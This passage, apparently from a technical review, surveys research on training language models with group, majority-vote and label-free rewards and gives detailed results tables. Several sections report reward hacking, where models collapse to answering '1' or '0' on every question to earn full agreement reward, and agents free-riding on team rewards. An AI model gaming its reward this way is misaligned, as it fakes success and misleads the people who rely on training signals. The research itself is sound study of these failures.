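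Leave-one-out credit also gives the model less to learn from, because it is zero unless the vote is close, so the vote-trained models moved less from their starting point in the same number of updates. Tang and colleagues found that training for a group goal looks better when they compare models at equal distances from the start, but that individual scoring may be better for a fixed number of updates. They suggest that individual scoring's more effective updates also explain its good test results.

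The 70-billion-parameter model showed no clear benefit on MATH. Its four-run vote was already right on about 90% of the training problems, which left few close votes to learn from. Tang and colleagues therefore used HARP, a set of about 4,300 harder problems, and measured performance on the same problems they trained on. With the 70B model, the three versions reached similar results, though leave-one-out credit did very slightly better. With the 8B model, the group methods did modestly better at a given distance from the starting model.

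### Why the gains on programming were larger

The same paper reports much larger gains for another group goal, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs is correct. Tang and colleagues trained a 70B Llama 3.1 model on competitive programming problems from CodeContests, with eight runs per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

| Attempts allowed | Test problems solved after individual scoring | After leave-one-out credit for pass@8 |
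|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 35.1% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 39.8% | 51.8% |

The gain carried over to TACO, another collection of programming problems. With 100 attempts, the model trained for pass@8 solved 18.0% of the hard TACO problems, compared with 11.8% for the model trained with individual scoring. With one attempt, the two models were almost level, at 7.8% and 8.1% respectively.

Pass@8 and voting differ largely in when a correct run changes the result. Under pass@8, a correct run earns credit only if the other seven fail. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens for 70% of its correct runs. In a four-run vote between two answers, a correct run changes the result only if exactly one of the other three is also correct. At 5% accuracy, this happens for 14% of correct runs, and the run then only turns a loss into a tie.

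The next table gives the slope of each goal with respect to single-run accuracy, again for a vote between two possible answers. Individual scoring has a slope of 1 throughout.

| Single-run accuracy | Four-run vote | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 5.59 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | below 0.01 |

On a problem that the model rarely solves, the training signal from pass@8 is more than five times as strong as the signal from individual scoring. It nearly disappears once the model solves the problem half the time, so training concentrates on difficult problems and does little to make the model repeat one successful approach. The signal from the four-run vote is never more than 1.5 times as strong as the signal from individual scoring, and it is weaker on difficult problems, so a large gain was unlikely.

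The two experiments differed in more than their goal, and the difficulty of the programming problems and the number of attempts probably account for part of the contrast. Training for pass@4 on MATH also brought only slight gains. The individually scored model did well on pass@4 in the test and fell behind only when the test allowed many more attempts, such as 16 or 64.

### A team that answers in turn

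Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC, their method for dividing a team's reward, on agents that answer one after another. The agents were four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, each with its own trainable add-on weights. They answered multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Each agent saw the earlier agents' reasoning and answers but was told to think independently.

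The team's reward was a blend of two scores:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{ind}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{cons}}$$

The score $r_{\text{ind}}$ is the share of agents with the correct answer. The correct-consensus score $r_{\text{cons}}$ is the share that chose the most common answer if that answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The two scores are equal when the most common answer is correct. They differ only when correct answers are outvoted, because $r_{\text{cons}}$ then gives them no credit. In a team of four, three correct answers score 0.75 under either measure, but one correct answer against three identical wrong ones scores 0.25 under $r_{\text{ind}}$ and zero under $r_{\text{cons}}$.

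With $\alpha=1$, the reward that Deshmukh and colleagues call the independence reward still adds the agents' results into one team reward, so it is not individual scoring in the sense used so far. The training method must then determine how much each agent contributed to that reward.

The experiments compared COSAC with three other methods. MA-GRPO gives every agent the shared reward. HA-GRPO reweights the runs to account for updates already made to earlier agents. C3 replays the later agents after changing one agent's answer, which requires extra calls to the scorer. The table gives the average team reward over all of training.

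| Team reward | COSAC | MA-GRPO | HA-GRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus, $\alpha=0$ | 0.721 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.564 |
| Blend, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.646 | 0.629 |
| Share correct, $\alpha=1$ | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.678 | 0.615 |

Deshmukh and colleagues define training regret as one minus this average. With the correct-consensus reward, COSAC's regret was 0.279, 17% lower than the 0.337 of MA-GRPO, the next best method. The reduction was about 19% with the blend and 7% with the share-correct reward. By the end of training at $\alpha=1$, MA-GRPO had a slightly higher reward than COSAC, 0.922 against 0.903.

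In one attempt, for example, the correct answer was A, and the four agents answered A, D, D and A. The tie went to A, for a team reward of 0.5. MA-GRPO gave every agent an advantage of −0.016, so they learned almost nothing from this attempt. COSAC used the other attempts in the batch to estimate what each answer was worth, and gave the agents advantages of +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138.

The experiment used only ten questions, which Deshmukh and colleagues chose because the agents initially disagreed and had room to improve. Each run trained the agents on a single question for 25 rounds. The results therefore measure how quickly a team settles on the answer to a repeated question and don't test whether it would do better on new questions. The standard errors at $\alpha=0$ were 0.029 for COSAC and 0.022 for MA-GRPO, both large relative to the difference of 0.058. C3 was limited to two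 initial attempts per round instead of eight to keep its scoring budget similar.

The rows also don't show which reward is best for a team. Since $r_{\text{cons}}$ is never higher than $r_{\text{ind}}$ for the same answers, the first row would be lower even if the agents behaved identically. A fair comparison would measure the voted accuracy of all three trained teams. COSAC's lead was smallest at $\alpha=1$, which is odd because the share of correct agents is an exact sum of individual contributions and should suit COSAC's additive formula best. With ten questions, this may be chance.

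A second experiment was also small, with only ten tasks. Four larger agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short Python programs, and only the final program received a score. COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MA-GRPO's, but one task, converting degrees to radians, produced 81% of the improvement in average reward. COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. COSAC also used four times the learning rate to compensate for its smaller credits.

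### Larger teams

The noise in a shared reward grows with the number of members, so dividing the reward should matter more in a large team. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in a simulation with simple agents that each choose among four actions. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better, with a normalised regret of 0.116 compared with 0.125 for COSAC. The methods were level with four agents. With ten, COSAC had a regret of 0.102 and the shared reward had 0.125. They ran each setting with 300 random seeds, and the standard errors were at most 0.002.

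Ben-Gal and Tong found a similar pattern when they trained routed teams of Llama-3.2-3B agents on GSM8K. With a credit based on removing one agent, teams of nine learned faster than with the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. The experiment was preregistered, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p=7.5\times10^{-5}$). With teams of three, Ben-Gal and Tong detected no difference between the signals.

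With a majority vote, adding runs to the group makes any one run less likely to be pivotal on most questions. These two experiments don't have that drawback. A router can pick a single good answer from nine, even if that answer would lose a vote.

### When a model writes the final answer

In *SPIRAL*, Hamid and colleagues replaced the vote with a model that reads several runs and writes a new solution. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using the same model to produce the initial runs and to combine them. For each problem, the model produced eight *search runs*. The trainer then formed four random subsets of four search runs, and the model wrote four *aggregation runs* from each subset. Only the final answers from these 16 aggregation runs received scores.

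An aggregation run's advantage is its own score minus the average for its subset. A search run receives the marginal set advantage, so its credit depends on how often the model finds the right answer after reading it. A search run with a wrong answer can therefore receive positive credit if it contains a helpful idea. The credit estimate is rough. Each search run appears in two of the four subsets on average, and about 6% appear in none. If the model succeeds half the time with a given subset, the success rate estimated from four aggregation runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

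Hamid and colleagues compared this with GRPO, which scored each run individually, and gave both methods the same token budget:

$$(8+16)\times4{,}096=12\times8{,}192=98{,}304$$

GRPO therefore had half as many runs per problem, and each could be twice as long.

The result depended on how the trained models spent extra computation at test time:

- With many independent attempts and credit for any success, SPIRAL was up to 11 times as efficient as GRPO.
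- With repeated rounds of reading four solutions and writing a new one, it scored up to 13.5% higher. (The paper's abstract gives 15%.)
- With longer single runs, the two models performed about equally.
- With majority voting, they also performed about equally.

Hamid and colleagues attribute the gain on independent attempts to greater variety. The model's word choices stayed less predictable during training than under GRPO, and the group reward put less pressure on it to settle early on one kind of solution. Practice at combining solutions can't directly explain this gain, because the test involved no combining. It could explain the gain from repeated rounds, since the GRPO model had no such practice. To separate the two effects, one could train the model to write final answers from several runs but score its search runs individually.

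The equal result for voting suggests that training for one way of combining runs doesn't necessarily help with another. A promising but incomplete solution can help a model write a correct one, but in voting it only counts toward a wrong answer.

### Free-riding on a shared result

A member of a group free-rides when it receives the group's reward without helping to earn it. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tasks where the best of several suggestions determines the score. They compared the shared reward, a winner-takes-all rule that rewards only the best suggestion, and Shapley credit.

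| Task | Before training | Shared reward | Winner takes all | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of papers (0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Data-science code (0 to 1) | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with viewing history (1 to 5) | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without history (1 to 5) | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

Shapley credit did best on all four. On film recommendations with viewing history, it also levelled off after about 160 training steps, while the shared reward took about 240.

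On the code task, each suggestion is either right or wrong, so winner-takes-all and Shapley credit both divide the reward equally among the correct suggestions and give the others nothing. Winner-takes-all still did poorly, and the gap between 0.418 and 0.510 must come from the scale of the credits or from chance. Scale could easily matter. Suppose two of four suggestions are correct and the group baseline is 0.7. An equal split gives each correct suggestion 0.5, which is below the baseline, so training would make both less likely. ShapE-GRPO multiplies the credit by the number of suggestions, which raises it to 2.

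*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies free-riding among separate agents. The agents audit software documentation in which another model has planted 20 contradictions. Each agent reports pairs of passages as contradictory, and the group's result is the combined list without duplicates. The group doesn't vote, so a false report stays on the list even if no other agent reports it.

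In one example of the problem, a group of three has four contradictions to find. A true report adds 0.25 to the group's score, and a false one subtracts 0.0625.

| Member's reports | Own-success reward | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report P, true report Q | +0.500 | +0.250 | +0.375 |
| True report P, one false report | +0.188 | +0.250 | +0.063 |
| Three false reports | −0.188 | +0.250 | −0.188 |

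The third member made only false reports, and without it the group would have scored 0.4375 instead of 0.25. The team reward still gives it as much as the others. The own-success reward penalises it, but gives each of the first two members full credit for the same discovery. Shapley credit splits the credit for that discovery between them and penalises each member for its own false reports.

In the training experiment, groups of four Qwen3.5-4B agents trained for 40 steps. The score was F1, which combines recall (the share of planted contradictions found) and precision (the share of reports that are true). If a group makes $r$ distinct reports, $h$ of them true, and there are $t$ contradictions to find, F1 is $2h/(r+t)$. The results below are percentages for documentation the agents had not seen in training.

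| Training reward | Recall, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, four agents | F1, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

Training an agent on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but groups of these agents did worse than groups of untrained ones. This can happen because agents tend to find the same true contradictions but make different mistakes. Suppose there are 20 contradictions to find. A bold agent makes two true reports and eight false ones, for an F1 of 13.3%, while a cautious agent makes one of each, for an F1 of 9.1%. If four bold agents find the same two contradictions but make different false reports, their combined list has two true reports and 32 false ones, for an F1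 of 7.4%. Under the same conditions, four cautious agents produce a list with one true report and four false ones, for an F1 of 8.0%.

The team reward also cut precision by more than half, but free-riding may not be the only cause. He et al. prove that another report raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. An untrained group of four has an F1 of 10.5%, so even a report with a 6% chance of being true raises its expected F1. After training on the team reward, groups of four had a slightly higher F1 than before. Making such unlikely reports hurt groups of eight, which start with a higher F1 and should be more selective.

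The rise in precision under Shapley credit is harder to explain. For independent runs, Shapley credit blends individual and group goals, so one would expect it to lower precision, as the own-success and team rewards both did. But these agents were not independent, because they read one another's messages. The method also passes half of each positive Shapley share to the agents whose messages a report cites, and adds part of the team reward.

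He and colleagues tested the citation rule in a version of the task where each agent could open only some of the documents. After 20 steps, F1 had risen by 3.0 points with the rule and by 2.5 without it, so most of the benefit came from the Shapley shares. By 40 steps, the full method had gained 4.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.4).

The comparison covers one model, 16 sets of documentation and two random seeds. The large improvement in groups of four shrank to 0.6 points of F1 in groups of eight. Shapley credit, team reward and own success keep the same ranking at both sizes, but the evidence that Shapley credit improves a larger group is weak.

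### Choosing what to score

Rewarding each run for its own success did damage in the audit, but it probably wouldn't in a vote between two answers. If it makes every run on a question more likely to be right, the vote on that question also becomes more accurate. False answers that lose the vote don't lower its score, and runs that give the same correct answer add votes for it instead of duplicating work. Scoring the vote mainly changes which questions receive the most training, whereas scoring a pooled list or a newly written answer can change which kinds of contribution the model should make.

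Scoring each run individually is therefore a sensible default for a vote when every run has a label, and the MATH test results give no strong reason to do otherwise. When only the group's output can be scored, the experiments with nine or ten agents favour estimating each member's contribution over giving every member the same reward, but the evidence is mixed for two to four agents.

None of these experiments compares all the relevant options for a majority vote. Tang and colleagues did not train with the plain shared reward, so their results can't show how much leave-one-out credit improves on it. Deshmukh and colleagues compared ways of dividing a team reward but did not train agents with rewards for only their own answers. A more complete experiment would train the same model separately with individual rewards, a shared reward for the vote and leave-one-out credit, then compare the accuracy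 of the majority vote on new questions.

The test set would also need to be large. If two models each have a voted accuracy of about 60% on separate samples of 5,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point. Testing both models on the same questions would usually reduce that error. Repeated training runs would still be necessary, because a difference of a point or two could also come from the random seed.

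## Training experiments in which the vote is the label

The trainer in these experiments has only the questions, whereas in the previous section it also knew the right answers. It gives each run an agreement reward. In 2025 this method produced large gains in mathematics, but longer training sometimes produced models that gave the same answer to every question.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

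In TTRL, the test-time method from the first section, Zuo and colleagues repeat four steps on each test question:

1. The model produces 64 runs.
2. A program extracts their final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. The trainer keeps 32 of the runs and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages and updates the model.

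The other 32 runs only vote, which makes the label steadier without adding computation to the update. When a question comes up again, the updated model votes again, so the label can change during training. Zuo and colleagues went through the 500 questions of MATH-500 ten times and the 30 questions of AIME 2024 eighty times, then tested the model on the same questions. The table gives single-run accuracy, in percent, before and after training. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics contest.

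| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training the 7B model on one benchmark without the true answers also improved its results on the others. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of the same model trained with the true answers.

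The trained models also became more accurate than the vote that supplied their first labels. On AMC, the 1.5B model's final single-run accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of its initial 16-run vote. If a model learned about each question separately, it could only move toward its initial majority answers, so something it learned on one question must have helped with others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports cases where training corrected a wrong majority answer, and the next section traces these question by question.

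Some of what carried over may have been simply learning to stop and state an answer. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the untrained 1.5B model was right only 26% of the time and wrote 2,339 tokens on average, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it was right 71% of the time and wrote 624 tokens on average. It could probably solve many of these problems before training. The agreement reward is well suited to training a model to finish, because a run that never reaches an answer can't match the label. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22% to 39%.

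### The lucky hit

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the 7B model's voted label was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this effect the "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly earns 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too. The untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

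If the label is right, every reward is right. If the label is wrong, two kinds of run get the wrong reward: those that gave the winning answer, which earn 1, and those that gave the correct answer, which earn 0. With $v$ for the winner's share of the runs and $p$ for the correct answer's share, the share of correct rewards is

$$1-v-p$$

The AIME figures therefore imply that on questions with a wrong label, $v+p$ averaged about $0.08/0.63$, or 13%.

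Suppose 32 runs answer a question, two of them correctly, and a wrong answer wins the vote. The number of correct rewards depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

| Wrong answers | Votes for the wrong winner | Correct runs | Other wrong runs | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 4 | 2 | 26 | 26 of 32 |
| Clustered | 26 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 32 |
| All the same | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 32 |

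A reward accuracy of 26 out of 32 is less reassuring than it sounds. Subtracting the group mean of 0.125 gives each of the four winning runs +0.875 and every other run −0.125, including the two correct ones, so the only answer this group makes more likely is a wrong one. Giving all 32 runs a reward of 0 would be more accurate, with 30 correct rewards, but would teach the model nothing. On AIME 2024, where the untrained model was right 12.9% of the time, rewarding no runs would have been about 87% accurate, not far below the 92% that TTRL achieved.

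Scatter also does little to weaken the push toward the wrong winner. With GRPO's scaling, the winners' share times their advantage is 0.33 in the scattered group and 0.39 in the clustered one. Scatter probably helps more by making the winner unstable. The next vote on the same question may pick a different wrong answer, so the pushes don't all go in one direction, while correctly labeled questions keep pushing the same way.

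*TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same gap in a method that shows the model its rewards in the prompt without updating its parameters. On AIME 2024, 16.6% of the labels and 71.7% of the rewards were right. In *TRUER* (2026), reward accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.2% during training on MATH-500, and by the end 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers. If the rewarded runs are also the voters, such errors always make up at least half of the total, because a wrong consensus answer has at least as many votes as the correct answer. In that case, a share of 82% means that the wrong consensus answers had, in total, more than four times as many votes as the correct answers they beat.

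Lucky hits also become rarer during training. As the model's runs agree more often, a wrong label gives more of them the wrong reward, and once all runs agree on a wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

### Improvement, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the same reward on larger training sets and tested the model on questions outside them. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the vote as the label and another with the true answers, using 32 runs per question. They then averaged each copy's single-run accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

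Training on votes and training on true answers gave similar results when the training set was 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 contest problems, they did equally well at first. Accuracy with votes then peaked at around twice the untrained model's level after about 400 to 600 updates, and fell sharply. Training on true answers kept improving the model, to a final accuracy that the peak with votes reached only about 75% of. Training on votes from the MATH problems also led to a collapse after more than two passes through the data.

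As accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped and the model moved abruptly away from its starting point. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with some incoherent tokens followed by a boxed 1. All its runs agreed, so it earned the maximum reward.

The tipping-point argument doesn't predict this outcome because it treats each question separately. The model would then settle on the answer it initially gave most often to each question, and 1 can't have been the most common answer to all of them. But a model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to answer 1 raises agreement on all questions at once, whereas learning to solve the problems raises it more slowly. Shafayat and colleagues expect collapse when the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, which fits the earlier collapse on harder problems. Collapse may also start on hard questions, since a common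 small number needs only a few votes to win when the other answers are scattered.

Two further results suggest the main problem is that the label changes with the model. When Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the untrained model, and kept them as fixed labels, training stayed stable and did about as well. A constant answer earns little reward from fixed labels, because they differ from question to question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

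A trainer with a few correct answers can also stop training before accuracy falls. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on all the test sets, and Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak with a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, or about 174 questions.

### Full reward for answering 0

Rahman and colleagues also trained several models on votes alone, using 1,024 questions per model. For each question, 16 runs voted and eight of them were used in the update. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 updates.

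At update 846, Qwen2.5-3B answered one question about how to prepare a sucrose solution with 100 grams of water and another about the top speed of a wheel that turns against friction. Its reasoning reached the right results, 68.4 grams of sucrose and a speed of $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the other runs also answered 0, so 0 became the label and each run earned the full reward of 1. Zhang and colleagues had warned a year earlier that this could happen.

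The reward depends only on the final answer, so a collapse can leave the reasoning intact, as it did here, or destroy it, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found signs of the milder kind of collapse in models trained on majority votes. After collapsing in mathematics training, these models did about as well as before on programming and general-knowledge tests, while models trained on their own confidence got worse on those tests too. Tests on other tasks could therefore miss a collapse.

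Rahman and colleagues suggest that one model held up when the others failed because of what it had learned before reinforcement learning began. In mathematics, the Llama model often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. To test their explanation, they further trained the untuned version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Training on votes then improved it substantially. When the 43,500 examples contained only final solutions, training on votes brought no such improvement, so the extra mathematical text was not enough by itself.

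### Strengthening whatever already leads

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the common effect of label-free rewards as *sharpening*, meaning that the model puts more probability on the outputs it already tends to produce. Like Zhang and colleagues, they conclude that under majority voting the probability of the leading answer approaches 1. They assume that the same answer wins every vote on a question and that each update makes it more likely. A KL penalty slows this drift but never stops it, because they measure the penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ therefore limits the rise in the answer's odds in a single update, not over the whole of training as before. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 60% could reach 80%, 92% and 97% after three updates, although real updates raise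 it by less.

To observe sharpening on single questions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence rather than agreement with a vote, and checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. On 22 problems, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

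The same process can amplify behaviour unrelated to mathematics. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added harmful prompts to the questions used for TTRL. A model that already responded fairly safely became safer, while a model vulnerable to those prompts became more harmful. Both lost some reasoning ability. Anyone who applies TTRL to prompts from unknown users therefore has to check safety and reasoning as well as accuracy on the target task.

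### What predicts when the gains stop

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the full DAPO set. Training on the majority vote at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but then accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of runs for five label-free rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 updates.

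Training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 different questions but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Every training run had 600 updates with 32 questions each, so the model went through a set of 32 questions 600 times and a set of 16,384 just over once. On a small set, the sampled runs soon agree on every question, and the model stops changing. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the sampled runs still disagree, and a constant answer would raise the reward on each of them.

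Training on a small test set, which He and colleagues conclude is a safe use of agreement rewards, is safe only for models that start with enough correct majorities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on several models in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and reported the accuracy of the final model, not the best accuracy reached during training. The table gives the accuracy percentages before and after training. The last column covers 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

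| Model | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8 → collapse | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 → 15.2 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
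| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3 → collapse | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapse |

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, yet both models that started below 1% on it collapsed. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on AIME 2025 with their own variant of the method. The labels were nearly all wrong throughout, the model's runs came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. Wrong labels don't always lead to collapse, since He and colleagues saw a model improve on AIME 2024 after training on 32 other questions with almost no correct labels. The losses on MMLU-Pro may be due to the set's larger size and its multiple-choice format, which limits how many different wrong answers the runs can give.

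Differences between models led He and colleagues to use collapse as a test of how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. They train the model on majority votes and record the *Model Collapse Step*, the update at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, a later collapse went with a larger gain from ordinary training. OLMo-2-7B collapsed after 34 updates and gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from ordinary training, while Qwen3-8B-Base lasted 383 updates and gained 17.1 points. The test uses less than a fifth of the tokens of an ordinary training run. He and colleagues say that it needs no true answers, but they define the step by reward accuracy, which requires true answers to calculate. A trainer without labels would need a substitute, such as the sudden jump in agreement.

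They also tried a label-free reward that doesn't depend on agreement. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the model checked its own expressions and earned a reward when it judged them correct. Its judgements became less accurate around update 200, as the model learned to exploit them, and then recovered. The share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, and agreement among runs doesn't make the check easier to pass. The experiment covered one kind of puzzle and two small models, but it suggests that training without labels can avoid the collapse when the reward tests something other than agreement.

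### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Whether more votes per question would have prevented these failures depends on why the labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues separate two causes. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or it is right but loses the vote by chance because the trainer samples only a limited number of runs.

For two possible answers and a model that is right with probability $p$, let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote over $m$ runs misses the model's most likely answer. Then

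$$\Pr(\text{wrong label})=\begin{cases}V_m & \text{if the most likely answer is right}\\ 1-V_m & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}\qquad V_m\le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$$

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, so adding runs makes the label more likely to be right in the first case and more likely to be wrong in the second.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on 30 others. On every question, $V_m$, the chance that the vote misses the most likely answer, is 32% with five runs and 5% with 65. Overall, 43% of the labels are wrong with five runs and 32% with 65. More runs reduce only the errors that come from chance, so the figure can't fall below 30%, the share of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong.

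*From the Inside Out* (2026) found that votes on AIME 2024 became more accurate as the number of runs rose from 8 to 256. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 runs during training on AMC and found that more runs gave steadier labels and steadier improvement.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the opposite effect with a model that judges whether work meets a given criterion. On the one-fifth of criteria where the model's single verdicts were usually wrong, one verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of seven 2.4%. A vote of nine was never right, but this follows from the method, which used the same nine verdicts to select these criteria.

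A small majority gives some warning that the consensus answer may be wrong. *RESTRAIN* (2025) sampled 32 runs per question from a trained model and found that the majority answer's chance of being correct was almost proportional to its number of votes. But a trainer can't tell from a large majority which source of error is affecting a particular question, and a collapsed model's wrong answers are unanimous.

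The two sources are separate only while the model stays fixed. Near the tipping point, a few votes lost by chance can make the wrong answer the most likely one, and later votes will then confirm the error no matter how many runs they include. Extra runs are therefore most useful early in training, on questions where the leading answers are close. But they don't prevent collapse. In He and colleagues' tests, training with 32 runs per question collapsed after fewer updates than training with fewer runs.

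## Measurements inside training runs: lost answers and cancelling errors

Accuracy curves show when training on votes stops helping, but not what happens to individual questions. Two 2026 studies examined the training runs themselves and reached opposite conclusions about the same reward. Lin, Kuai and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each question through TTRL and found that models lost far more correct answers than they learned. Wilson, Huang and Huang, in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates and found that training on votes moves a model in almost the same direction as training on true answers.

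### Following each question

Lin and colleagues trained three models on four mathematics benchmarks. They went through the AIME questions 60 times and the AMC and MATH-500 questions 30 times. For each question they recorded the *label accuracy*, which they define as the share of runs that gave the correct answer. They averaged it over the first three checkpoints and over the last five, and used the two averages to sort the questions into six categories.

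| Category | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 0.7 | at least 0.6 |
| Degraded | at least 0.5 | more than 0.2 below initial |
| Learned | below 0.15 | at least 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | more than 0.15 below initial |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | any other value |
| Always wrong | below 0.15 | below 0.5 |

Over all three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of questions were stable, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% learned. That is 31 degraded questions for every learned one. The models differed greatly, as the MATH-500 results show:

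| Model | Stable | Degraded | Learned | Single-run accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

By these percentages, Llama's 269 degraded MATH-500 questions make up nearly four-fifths of all degraded cases in the combined figure. Lin and colleagues found the most damage where a model could often solve the questions but not reliably. On AIME 2024, only one of 30 questions degraded for Llama, since it had few correct answers to lose.

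Under these categories, a loss is easier to record than a gain. A question that falls from 100% to 79% meets the condition for "degraded" (and also the one for "stable"), while a question that rises from 20% to 100% counts only as "marginal stable". Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500, but only 0.4% of the questions count as learned.

The reported accuracy changes are also inconsistent. Llama's degraded questions lost 63 points of label accuracy on average. Weighting the change in each category by its size gives an overall fall of about 36 points, but single-run accuracy on the same 500 questions rose by 8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives a fall of 9 points against a reported rise of 4. Average accuracy can hide damage to individual questions, as Lin and colleagues argue, but averaging can't turn a net fall into a rise, so the two measures must differ in which runs they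 cover or how they score them. Until someone explains the difference, the 53.8% is weak evidence for how much of MATH-500 the model could no longer solve.

### How a correct answer disappears

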